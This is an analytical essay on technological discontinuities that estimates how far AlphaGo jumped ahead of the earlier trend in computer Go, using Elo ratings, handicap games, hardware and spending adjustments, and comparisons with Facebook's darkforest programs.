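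The printing press shows how a strict standard can also exclude real jumps. The price of books fell sharply after its invention, but AI Impacts' data are uncertain, and the price had apparently fallen by a similar amount when paper replaced parchment. Book production was about 180 years ahead of trend in 1500, but the data have only one point per century, and a series this noisy often departs from its trend by a hundred years. AI Impacts is more confident that growth in book production sped up, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43. Sempere thinks requiring robustness excludes too many jumps that probably happened but left poor data. That is a reasonable complaint about the count, but a lower standard would also admit cases like Columbus's second voyage.

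A reader of *a prior for technological discontinuities* objected that anyone who searches enough archives can find some metric that rose smoothly, so calling a technology continuous means very little. The reader's example was shipbuilding, which may have progressed smoothly in Europe but not for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the study had not searched for smooth metrics, and that radar still counted as a jump even though it had gone through several versions during the war. The reader is right that steady progress can have sudden effects on people who were not following it. Measuring that suddenness would require different data, such as the forecasts that Tushman and Anderson used.

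Even a reliable estimate of the share of trends with a jump isn't enough to work out how likely a jump is next year. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per trend over a decade. This rate is low partly because some trends go back thousands of years, with little progress and few records for most of that time. The jumps still account for an average of 14% of all the progress in a trend.

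Sempere found that technologies with a big jump took an average of 88 years to have it, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start if that was later. This suggests a yearly chance of about 1%, but only for technologies that will eventually jump. Roughly 90% never have a large, robust jump, and including them lowers the chance to around 0.1% a year. That matches AI Impacts' rate, though the agreement is partly luck, since the two calculations cover very different periods and use different definitions.

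These averages also include technologies that may have little in common with AI. Only two of AI Impacts' trends, computer chess and image recognition, were about AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. Even if half of all AI trends contained such a jump, there would be a one-in-four chance that two trends picked at random would both lack one.

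## How large the jump in Go was

Go was not one of the 38 trends that AI Impacts measured. But according to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the group had called recent Go programs a particularly important case in its list of research projects, and had proposed measuring their Elo ratings, adjusted for hardware. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to better than any human, but this doesn't show whether there was a jump in the last of those years.

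Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, roughly estimated the size of the jump in a written discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. His calculation can be redone using ratings and match results, and most reasonable ways of doing so put the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui between slightly behind the old trend and eight years ahead of it.

### The record before AlphaGo

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Some of the evidence came from the Ing Cup, a contest for programs that ran until 2000. The winner then played young trainees of about 6 dan, who gave it a handicap, with bigger prizes for winning with fewer stones. Progress in these games averaged slightly under a stone a year but was uneven. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another time it did not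 change for three years. Some of this unevenness came from the rules, which only allowed the handicap to change by two stones at a time.

Ranks on KGS are more reliable, since they depend on games against many human users. In August 2010, *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (yoyoma, 2010) reported that Zen19, a version of Zen, was the first program to hold 3 dan for at least 20 games. Another version had reached 5 dan by June 2011 (*Computers reach 5d on KGS*, 2011). By March 2012 it was 6 dan and had won 7 of its 14 rated games at that level (*Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 2012). Zen had risen three grades in nineteen months, nearly twice the usual pace. In a poll attached to the 2012 post, 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan within two years.

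Progress in computer Go stalled. DeepMind's paper still listed 6 dan as the best rank for both Crazy Stone and Zen. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that a version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

### Working out strength from handicap games

Nick Wedd built a second series from matches between humans and programs and plotted it in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. He put all the human players on one scale, counting a 9-dan professional as a 9-dan amateur and each professional grade below that as a third of a stone weaker. He then subtracted the handicap, counting n stones as n − ½, so a 9-dan professional who gave four stones counted as a 5½-dan amateur.

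If the human loses, Wedd draws a black band from one stone below this adjusted strength to the bottom of the graph, because the program is unlikely to be that weak. If the human wins, he draws a white band from one stone above the adjusted strength to the top, because the program is unlikely to be that strong. The bands are partly transparent, so they look denser where several results agree. The program's strength probably lies between the black and the white.

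In late 1997, for example, three 6-dan trainees each gave eleven stones to Handtalk, then the world's leading program. Two of the trainees lost and one won. Wedd adjusts their strength to 6 kyu to account for the handicap. The black band therefore starts at 7 kyu and the white band at 5 kyu, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu.

The same method shows the stall after 2012. In March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap. Computer-go.info records that in 2015 DolBaram beat another 9-dan professional, Cho Chikun, with four stones, but Crazy Stone lost to him with three. Results at four stones were mixed in 2013 and 2014. The best programs therefore stayed at around 5½ dan from 2012 to 2015. Games without a handicap give a similar level, since Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone in 2014 and Zen in 2015, both by three games to one.

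Wedd lists several weaknesses in his data. The programs ran on anything from a two-core laptop to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors. The humans' ranks come from national and online systems that differ considerably, but he treats nearly all of them alike. The programs that played were sometimes a grade or so weaker than the best of their time. His scale is also a problem for measuring AlphaGo, because it gives every 9-dan professional the same strength, even one as good as Lee Sedol.

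Humans could also learn to exploit a program. In 1998, Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave Handtalk a twenty-stone handicap and still won, after studying its mistakes over many games. Wedd thinks this has mattered less since 2008, because programs that use Monte Carlo methods play partly at random and do not reliably repeat a mistake.

### DeepMind's ratings

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo with other programs in a tournament where each had up to five seconds per move. They used a program called BayesElo to find the ratings that best explained all the results.

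| Player | Rank | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 5 kyu | 431 |
| Pachi | 2 dan | 1,298 |
| Zen | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 6 dan | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | – | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | professional 2 dan | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | – | 3,140 |

The distributed version, which spread its search over many machines, played Fan Hui. The single-machine version won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. A score this one-sided gives only a rough estimate of the gap in strength. If all 495 games had been against one opponent, a second loss would have lowered the estimated gap by about 120 Elo points.

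Games with a handicap are more informative. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen after giving each four stones. The handicap was worth only three free moves, because AlphaGo kept the 7.5 points that White normally gets for playing second. It raised Crazy Stone's rating from 1,929 to 2,526, or about 200 points per free move. At that rate, the gap of 961 points between Crazy Stone and single-machine AlphaGo equals nearly five free moves. Judging by the 77% score alone, the gap is about four free moves, since that score corresponds to a rating lead of 210 points on top of the three free moves.

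The position of human players on this scale is much less certain. It rests on Fan Hui's ten games against AlphaGo, which Silver and colleagues added to the tournament results without allowing for the difference in time limits. AlphaGo's score of 80% in those games corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, close to the 232 in the table, but with so few games the true lead could be between zero and about 500 points. The gap between AlphaGo and the other programs comes from the tournament, so this uncertainty does not affect it.

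### The jump in years

Christiano starts from Grace's rate of one stone a year. He puts the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 dan and, using DeepMind's ratings, estimates that AlphaGo was four to five stones stronger about four years later. He attributes one of those stones to more computing power. By these estimates, AlphaGo was close to the old trend.

Christiano's starting level is slightly too low, because Zen had reached 6 dan by March 2012. But the programs that AlphaGo beat by four to five stones in DeepMind's tournament were also 6 dan, so the correction does not change his conclusion.

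At DeepMind's conversion rate of 230 points per stone, distributed AlphaGo was 5.3 stones stronger than Crazy Stone. At one stone a year, that is 5.3 years of progress. Subtracting the 3.6 years between March 2012 and October 2015 leaves a jump of 1.7 years, or 0.6 years for the single-machine version. If the calculation instead starts from the best programs just before the match with Fan Hui, there is almost no time to subtract, so the distributed version's jump is 5.3 years.

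The same calculation in Elo gives bigger jumps if earlier progress was slower than 230 points a year. Christiano estimates it was about 200. DeepMind's tournament suggests it may have been even slower, because GnuGo and Crazy Stone were ten grades apart on KGS but only 1,498 points apart in the tournament, or about 150 points per grade. This table shows the jump in years for the distributed version.

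| Measure and earlier rate | From March 2012 | From just before October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Wedd's scale, one stone a year | −1.4 | 2.2 |
| DeepMind's stones, one a year | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Elo, 200 points a year | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Elo, 150 points a year | 4.5 | 8.1 |

The first row uses only games against humans. Fan Hui counts as a 6⅔-dan amateur on Wedd's scale, and winning eight games out of ten puts AlphaGo about one stone above him. That makes AlphaGo only 2.2 stones better than the earlier programs, which were at 5½ dan, so it had not yet caught up with the old trend. Wedd may have put the professional grades too close together, or games between programs may exaggerate how much better one is than another. With only ten games against one professional, it is hard to tell which.

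The choice of starting date matters about as much as the choice of scale. March 2012 is the right start for judging whether AlphaGo was ahead of the long-term trend, since part of its gain made up for the stall. But measuring from the later date better describes what people following computer Go experienced. Someone who looked at the best programs in September 2015 and assumed progress of one stone a year would not have expected AlphaGo's strength until about 2021.

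None of these figures reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump, but a slower earlier trend could bring the total above ten. Wedd's series rises by about ten stones in the eighteen years from Handtalk in 1997 to the programs of 2015, or 0.56 stones a year. At that rate, a gain of 5.3 stones equals 9.4 years of progress, or more than 14 years if 150 points count as a stone. However, Handtalk's level is based on three games, which makes this trend less reliable than one drawn from Grace's three decades of data. AlphaGo's jump in October 2015 could therefore have been moderate, but it was not robust.

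Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had looked back and found a metric that made AlphaGo seem predictable. He considered going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional in four years an enormous leap. He also doubted that the earlier programs had been 5 dan, since they might have reached that level only in fast games.

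Christiano replied that he used "stone" only as a name for a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph he relied on was older than AlphaGo. Grace published the rate of one stone a year in 2013, which answers the charge of hindsight. The matches against Dickhut also largely answer the doubt about fast games, since each player had an hour plus overtime. But Yudkowsky was right that the unit matters, as the different rates in the table show.

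### What forecasters expected

Silver and colleagues cite three works for their statement that beating a professional had seemed at least a decade away. Two are from 2000 and 2002, when a forecast of at least a decade would have been correct. The third is a 2014 article in *Wired*. Brundage reports that Rémi Coulom, who created Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that it would take about ten more years. If Coulom meant 2024, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui more than eight years earlier than he expected. The best programs had made little visible progress for two years, which may have made him pessimistic.

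Other forecasts were much closer. At a conference in 2015, Michael Bowling, who had led work on a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go programs were at most five years away. They arrived well before then. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage reckoned was one year too early. Improvement of one stone a year gives the same forecast, since the best program was 5 dan in June 2011 and would have reached 9 dan, the rank of a top professional on Wedd's scale, in 2015.

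Brundage acknowledges that Yamashita might have given a later date if he had repeated the exercise during the stall. He thinks AlphaGo may have arrived a few years earlier than the performance of earlier programs suggested, which fits most of the table. He also notes that nobody had systematically asked experts about Go, so the claim that they were wrong by a decade relies on a few selected opinions. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". That fairly describes the change from the programs people could use in 2015, though the departure from the long-term trend was small.

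### The versions that followed

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 was about 600 points stronger than the distributed version of five months earlier. Brundage puts Lee at around 3,500 on DeepMind's scale, and a score of four games to one corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, so this version was at roughly 3,740. That rating is very approximate because it is based on only five games.

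Later versions are harder to rate because no human could test their limits. Christiano estimates that "AlphaZero" was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, but he links to the paper on AlphaGo Zero. Adding 3,200 to Crazy Stone's rating puts AlphaGo Zero at about 5,130. Grace reports that the new version of October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. This corresponds to a lead of about 360 points, which puts the May version at roughly 4,770.

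This table compares each version with the trend before AlphaGo, starting from the 6-dan programs of March 2012. The figures are rounded to whole years because the later ratings are so rough.

| Version | Approximate Elo | Years ahead at 230 points a year | At 200 | At 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui match, October 2015 | 3,140 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Lee Sedol match, March 2016 | 3,740 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
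| Ke Jie match, May 2017 | 4,770 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,130 | 8 | 10 | 16 |

By 2017 AlphaGo was about ten years ahead of the old trend, using Christiano's estimate of the earlier rate of progress. But this lead built up over several versions. The largest step after the first version, from the Lee Sedol version to the Ke Jie version, was worth under six years of progress, even if the earlier rate was only 150 points a year. Between October 2015 and October 2017, AlphaGo gained about 1,000 points a year, five times Christiano's estimate. This looks more like a smaller jump followed by two years of much faster progress than like a single ten-year jump.

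Christiano's estimate changed during the discussion. He first calculated in stones and suggested that the final system was five or six years ahead. Less than three hours later he repeated the calculation in Elo and got eleven years. He reduced this to seven to nine, partly because the system used more computing power and partly because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. In a later edit he settled on ten. His conclusion that AlphaGo was roughly on trend therefore applies to the version that beat Fan Hui, not to the 2017 versions.

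Games against humans also put the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo close to the old trend. Lee was ranked 9 dan and won one game, so AlphaGo was probably between 8 and 10 dan on Wedd's scale. At the old rate of one stone a year, programs at 5½ dan in March 2012 would have reached 9½ dan by March 2016. Ke Jie, who also counts as 9 dan, lost all three of his games in 2017. His match therefore gives only a minimum for AlphaGo's strength by then, and the improvement since the Lee match can't be measured from it.

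Progress also sped up outside DeepMind. In March 2016 Zen beat the 9-dan professional Kobayashi Koichi with a three-stone handicap, and that summer it had mixed results against 9-dan professionals with two stones. Later that year it won one of three games against Cho Chikun with no handicap, according to computer-go.info. In 2015, Cho had beaten Crazy Stone after giving it three stones.

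## Allowing for hardware, money and effort

AlphaGo ran on far more computing power than earlier Go programs, and a much larger team built it. A graph of playing strength against dates can't show whether DeepMind had found a better way to play Go or had mostly spent more on it. To find out, a researcher can redraw the graph with computing power, spending or researcher-years on the horizontal axis.

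### Changing the horizontal axis

Suppose the hypothetical machines of 2000, 2005 and 2010, which scored 100, 110 and 120, cost $1 million, $4 million and $16 million. Each doubling of the budget then added five points. If the 2012 machine that scored 150 cost about $1 billion, its budget was about six doublings above the 2010 machine's, and the same relation predicts a score of about 150. The machine is therefore on trend when scores are plotted against spending, although it is thirteen years early when they are plotted against dates.

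Once we adjust for spending, the jump is in the budget instead of the score. Spending had been doubling every two and a half years, so six doublings in two years put the budget thirteen years ahead of its trend. The adjustment helps to explain the jump in the score, but anyone whose plans assumed that no machine would score 150 before 2025 was still wrong in 2012.

If the 2012 machine had cost $128 million, the old relation would have predicted 135 points. The extra 15 points equal three doublings, so a developer using the earlier methods would have needed to spend eight times as much to match the result. An adjusted jump is therefore easiest to state as a multiple of the input. To convert that multiple into years, a researcher also needs to know how quickly efficiency had been improving.

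Each version of the graph answers a different question.

| Horizontal axis | Question |
|---|---|
| Date | When did the ability arrive, compared with what people expected? |
| Computing power used to run the system | Does the new program make better use of the same machine? |
| Computing power used to train the system | Does the new method learn more from the same amount of calculation? |
| Spending | Could someone have had this result earlier by paying for it? |
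| Researcher-years | Was the research unusually productive, or was there more of it? |

Allowing for hardware, money or effort can give different answers for the same system. For example, a program may be expensive to train but cheap to run, or a small team may get a strong result by using a huge computer.

### AlphaGo's processors and its team

DeepMind tested AlphaGo with different amounts of hardware, and Brundage used the results to ask how much of its strength came from the hardware. The smallest version he discusses used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics chip (GPU), and was rated around 2,200. That is only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and Brundage thought the newest version of Zen might have been at least as strong. The single-machine version that DeepMind compared with other programs had the same 48 CPUs but eight GPUs, and was rated 2,890. The largest version used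 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and was rated well above 3,000.

Hardware alone therefore took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had done the project ten or twenty years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one step. Ten or twenty years earlier, the algorithms probably could not have produced a superhuman player. The size of a jump can depend on when someone first tries a method as well as how good the method is.

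The other programs had much less hardware. Brundage found none that used more than about 36 CPUs, and Crazy Stone used no GPUs. The closest match was darkfmcts3, a Go program from Facebook that also used neural networks. Its biggest version had 64 GPUs but only 8 CPUs. Darkfmcts3 held a solid 5-dan rank on KGS, two or three grades higher than a few months earlier.

DeepMind also had more people working on Go. Brundage counts 15–20 on AlphaGo and one or two at Facebook, and says the AlphaGo team was considerably larger than any other he knew of in computer Go. Several of its members, including David Silver and Aja Huang, already knew a lot about Go programs. Comparing the largest version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore sets a large team with massive hardware against a small team with modest hardware. Brundage proposes tracking separate records for at least these two categories.

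Brundage most wanted to compare AlphaGo with Facebook's darkfmcts3 on equivalent hardware, but the two programs used different mixes of CPUs and GPUs, and darkfmcts3 was offline by then. He also suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. Without such tests, he could conclude only that AlphaGo probably played better than earlier programs on the same hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison implied.

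"The same hardware" is hard to define here. GPUs are useful for running neural networks, but Crazy Stone didn't use them, so adding eight would have changed nothing. Limiting AlphaGo to one GPU takes away hardware it was designed to use. A fairer test might give each developer the same budget and let them choose the machine.

The earlier trend also needs adjusting, because faster computers supplied some of the roughly one stone a year that Go programs had been gaining. Subtracting the effect of hardware from AlphaGo's gain but not from the trend would understate how far AlphaGo exceeded expectations. If hardware supplied half of the earlier progress, an assumption made only for illustration, better software supplied half a stone a year. The one-GPU AlphaGo was about 1.2 stones stronger than Crazy Stone, or 2.4 years of software progress at that rate. The eight-GPU version was 4.2 stones stronger,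 or 8.4 years. Since 3.6 years had passed since March 2012, the one-GPU version was 1.2 years behind the trend and the eight-GPU version was 4.8 years ahead. Whether AlphaGo beat the trend therefore depends on which version counts as having hardware equal to Crazy Stone's.

Brundage also wanted to allow for training data, since AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games played on KGS, but he did not know what other programs had trained on. AlphaGo Zero later learned without human games, which settled part of this question, but that did not establish how strong the 2015 version would have been without them.

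### What chess shows about hardware

Chess has a much better record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs by having them play thousands of games against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the top rating from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump of ten years or more. The only notable departure from regular progress is a four-year jump in 2008.

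Part of that jump came from faster hardware. SSDF moved some programs from a 1,200 MHz computer with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz computer with 2 GB, just as a new program, Rybka 3, overtook its predecessor. Grace separated the two effects using two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware. Ratings on those lists also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, but by less. The difference was roughly 120 Elo points, which is also how much the average program on SSDF's list improved at the time. If chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, as on Felten's graph, the new hardware accounts for 2.4 of the four years.

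A standard-hardware list therefore measures software progress only between hardware upgrades. It also leaves out specially built machines such as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the regular SSDF curve is weak evidence about whether Deep Blue was a jump.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, redrew the history of both games against computing power. In chess, ten times as much computing power went with 242 more Elo points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. In Go, the gain was almost the same, at 246 points, but computing power explained only 49%. The typical distance of a program from the fitted line was about 400 points in Go, compared with 180 in chess. A Go program could therefore be 400 points above the line without being unusual. (These points are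 not comparable with DeepMind's, because Thompson and colleagues used the European federation's conversion from ranks to ratings.)

The 88% of chess progress attributed to hardware includes gains from better software, because programs with more computing power were usually newer. It therefore can't be read as hardware's own share. Thompson and colleagues mention a study in which a modern chess program, running on an ordinary 1994 computer, reached Kasparov's level. With that software, a cheap machine could have matched him several years before Deep Blue did. They argue that experiments in these fields prove that more computing power improves performance. That is true, but the experiments don't measure how much of the past improvement computing power caused.

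### Old methods on modern hardware

A direct way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to test all four combinations of old and new. Suppose an old program is rated 2,000 on an old computer and 2,400 on a new one, while a new program is rated 2,100 on the old computer and 2,900 on the new one. The new program adds 100 points on the old computer but 500 on the new one, so software has no single correct share of the total 900-point gain.

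AI Impacts has proposed trying old neural-network methods on modern hardware, which would fill in one of these combinations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did something similar for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, training models with older methods on modern hardware.

They start from Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To measure efficiency, they compare how much computing power two methods need for the same result. If the old method needs an amount C and the new one needs C / f(C), the gain is f(C). Because the gain is a function of C, it can change with the scale of training.

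Gundlach and colleagues first removed individual improvements from a small modern model, including those to its activation functions, its normalisation and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. Most of these improvements had each reduced the computing power needed for training by less than half. Together, all the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the standard type of network for language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a higher figure, 21.7, because the effects of some improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total efficiency gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

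The rest of the gain appears to depend on scale. In 2017 researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a modern Transformer to reach a modest target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, and estimate that switching to an early Transformer contributed a factor of 352. Dividing computing power better between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, their total is 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

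This extrapolation goes far beyond the models they tested, which had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and a small change in the slope of the LSTM curve would greatly change the result at 2023 scale. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might have done better with as much tuning as researchers have given Transformers. The finding that the gap widened within the range they tested is more reliable than the figure of 352.

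The choice of baseline can also determine whether a series of models shows any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider ever larger models that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers, which amounts to zero progress.

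AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone may have depended on scale in the same way. A good comparison would run both programs on machines of several sizes, because testing them only on a small computer could understate what DeepMind had achieved, and testing them only on a large cluster could exaggerate what the method offered to a small team.

### Training budgets and the falling cost of Go

DeepMind used an exceptional amount of computing power to train the later versions of AlphaGo. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) examines models that used more training computation than any before them. From 2015 to 2022, the record amount of computation doubled about once a year if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included, but faster, at a pace similar to that of 2010–2015, if they are left out. Both programs date from 2017, so including them raises the early part of the curve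 and makes later growth look slower.

By 2017 AlphaGo had built up a lead of roughly ten years, but its training budgets were also far ahead of their time. To find out how much of the lead came from the extra computation, someone would have needed to train AlphaGo Zero with an ordinary budget for 2017, or an older method with DeepMind's budget.

Strong Go programs soon became much cheaper to build. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that David Wu's open-source project KataGo cut the computing power needed to train a very strong program from scratch by a factor of 40. Jang is not certain whether KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero, so the factor of 40 may not compare programs of equal strength. By 2026, he says, a few thousand dollars of rented computing could do what had taken DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars.

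These figures imply that the cost fell by a factor of very roughly 1,000. If KataGo's factor of 40 accounts for part of that, a factor of about 25 is left for cheaper computing, later improvements, and the benefit of knowing which design works. Jang also credits language models that write code with reducing the labour. DeepMind had to pay for its failed experiments too, most of which someone rebuilding AlphaGo can skip.

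The low cost in 2026 suggests that much of DeepMind's original expense went on being first, although it doesn't mean that a small team could have built AlphaGo cheaply in 2015. On a graph of strength against spending, the expense of being first will appear as part of the cost of strength.

### Was Go simply underfunded?

Christiano argues that AlphaGo improved so much on earlier programs because very few people had been working on Go, which left many improvements for a well-funded team to find. In an established industry, many teams compete for every improvement and find the easy ones early, so each new advance adds only a little. He expects AI to become more like such an industry as it grows more valuable. In 2021 he estimated annual spending on AI research at around $10 billion and expected it to reach trillions before AI transformed the economy.

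To predict AlphaGo Zero, Christiano would want to know how progress depends on research spending, and how it changes when work moves from a single programmer to a large team. He thought a graph that accounted for these factors would look fairly ordinary, but admitted that he did not know much detail about the history of board-game programs. Nobody in the discussion provided the spending figures, so the claim remains untested for Go.

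Yudkowsky doubts that investment will arrive early enough to smooth out the important advances. A company may commit $100 million only after an exciting result, and a slightly weaker system may never produce one. Even financial markets, where many well-informed people can trade easily, sometimes react late and then swing sharply, and he sees no reason to expect more foresight from investors in AI. The Wright brothers' aircraft came from a few people working on the right design, and he thinks a decisive AI system could resemble it more than a mature industry's next product.

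Christiano replied that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In an important field, people notice a new technology and invest in it before it takes the lead, so a forecaster can compare two steady curves and estimate when they will cross. Computer Go gives this some support, since Facebook's program was gaining strength from neural networks before the public knew about AlphaGo. But Christiano made an exception for large private projects. If a company puts in twenty person-years before announcing anything, it sees gradual progress while outsiders see a jump. AlphaGo, with its team of 15–20 people, fits that description well.

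One critic objected that the argument depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Before the Wright brothers, few people were building powered aeroplanes, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Governments had likewise spent heavily on explosives for centuries before the first nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone had worked on fission bombs. After any jump, a defender of Christiano's view could say that the specific technology responsible had received little attention.

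Christiano answered that this objection applies equally to solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. If neglected approaches often overtook well-funded ones without warning, the history of technology should contain many examples, and he thinks it contains few. The critic replied that a jump in one neglected area can matter far more than steady progress everywhere else. The critic also suggested that smooth progress may attract workers rather than result from their numbers. A field with many small improvements to find attracts many workers because ordinary researchers can make progress in it. Its smoothness would then come from the kind of problem, and adding people to a different kind of problem would not make progress smooth.

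The boundary problem is serious for explanations made afterwards, but a forecaster can avoid it by defining the field in advance as everyone trying to improve a particular metric. For strength at Go, that means counting the people and money behind Zen, Crazy Stone, darkfmcts3 and the other programs before looking at AlphaGo. Go was a small field by this definition. A surprising advance in one small field is consistent with Christiano's theory, but it can't show that large fields progress smoothly.

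### One task and many

Hanson accepts that a small team can produce a sudden improvement in a single product. He considers this normal in software, so he does not see AlphaGo as much of an outlier, even if its gain was abrupt. A nation's economy grows more steadily because it combines the work of many teams, and each innovation affects only a small part of it. General AI would need abilities across almost the whole range of mental work in an economy. Hanson therefore thinks a jump in a Go program is weak evidence about whether one team could suddenly pull ahead in everything.

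Even a large gain at one game can consist of many small improvements. A reader of Hanson's argument gave the example of Arimaa, a board game in which a program had recently beaten the human champion. The winning program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less.

AlphaGo Zero made some of Hanson's readers less confident in his view, because it replaced much of the machinery specific to Go with one general learning method. Hanson considered it one more useful tool among the many that general AI would need. The method worked beyond Go, but it was best suited to games in which the whole position is visible and the choice of moves is limited. Running a company or a city meets neither condition. AlphaGo Zero is some evidence that a simple method can replace a complicated one, but little evidence of how many different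 kinds of work one such method could take over at once.

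## Comparing the winner with the second-best attempt

A trend line compares a new record with earlier records but doesn't show how well everyone else was doing at the time. Researchers therefore can't use it to tell whether one developer pulled ahead or the whole field sped up. To find out, they need to compare the winning system with the second-best attempt, meaning its strongest alternative. This may be a rival's program or a design that the winner's own developer tried and discarded.

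### What the gap to the runner-up adds

In the hypothetical trend from the first section, the record rises by two points a year and should reach 124 in 2012. This table gives four possible results for that year.

| | Best rival close behind | Best rival far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Winner on trend | Winner 124, rival 122 | Winner 124, rival 104 |
| Winner off trend | Winner 150, rival 148 | Winner 150, rival 124 |

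If the winner scores 124 and the best rival 104, the same firm may have set every record for years. In that case the score wouldn't surprise anyone who followed the record, even though the rival is ten years behind at the usual pace. If the winner scores 150 and a rival scores 148, the record is thirteen years early, but neither firm has much of an advantage. The jump probably comes from something they share, such as a new component both bought. The rival's 148 also makes it less likely that the winner's score is a measurement error.

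Researchers can measure the gap between the winner and the second-best attempt in points or in time. If the winner scores 150 and the runner-up 124, the gap is 26 points, or 13 years of progress at the old rate of two points a year. But if the runner-up copies the winning design and scores 150 in 2014, two years after the winner, catching up took only those two years. Researchers can calculate the gap in points immediately, but they have to wait to learn the catch-up time. Part of any gap may also be luck, since one team will usually finish ahead even when several are equally good.

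### Facebook's darkforest programs

Zen lost publicly to the amateur Dickhut in October 2015, the same month that AlphaGo privately beat Fan Hui, according to the International Go Federation's *Deep Learning Takes Computer Go to the Professional Level*. Zen and Crazy Stone held the previous record, so AlphaGo's lead over them is the same 1,211 Elo points as its gain over that record. Comparing AlphaGo with the runner-up adds information only if another program had overtaken those two, and DeepMind's tournament left out the programs most likely to have done so.

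One of these came from Facebook. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had been working on it since May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes four versions, which they tested against human players on KGS.

| Program | Method | KGS rank |
|---|---|---|
| darkforest | Network that predicts the next move, no search | 1 kyu to 1 dan |
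| darkfores1 | Network that predicts the next three moves, no search | 2 dan |
| darkfores2 | darkfores1 with further tuning, no search | 3 dan |
| darkfmcts3 | darkfores2 with Monte Carlo tree search | 5 dan |

Predicting three moves instead of one gives the network more to learn from in each position. It hardly improved the prediction of the next move, but it raised the share of games won against the program Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points. Predicting three moves does not explain all of the improvement from darkforest to darkfores1, because Tian and Zhu also switched from amateur games to a collection that included professional ones.

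A network that Clark and Storkey had published earlier in 2015 played at an estimated 4 to 5 kyu, so darkfores2 was six or seven grades stronger. The comparison is rough because the estimate for the older network came from games against programs rather than humans. But networks that played without any search were improving much faster than the record, which rose one stone a year. They were too weak to enter the record series, so anyone who watched only the best programs would have missed their progress.

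The networks at Facebook and DeepMind were also close in strength. Facebook's darkfores2 won 72.6% of its games against Pachi running 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues report that DeepMind's strongest policy network won 85% against Pachi, and that the best earlier network had won 11%. These results put darkfores2 about 130 Elo points behind DeepMind's network, or little more than half a stone, and about 530 points ahead of the earlier network. The teams used different versions of Pachi, so the 130 points are approximate. Even so, AlphaGo's lead of several stones must have come mostly from what DeepMind built around its network.

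With search, darkfmcts3 was about as strong as the older commercial programs. It won one game and lost one against a Korean 6-dan professional who gave it a four-stone handicap, which puts it at about 4½ dan on Wedd's scale. On 10 January 2016 it came third of eight in a tournament on KGS, behind Zen and DolBaram. Tian and Zhu write that it was winning its game against Zen but lost because of a bug in its time management, and would otherwise have come first.

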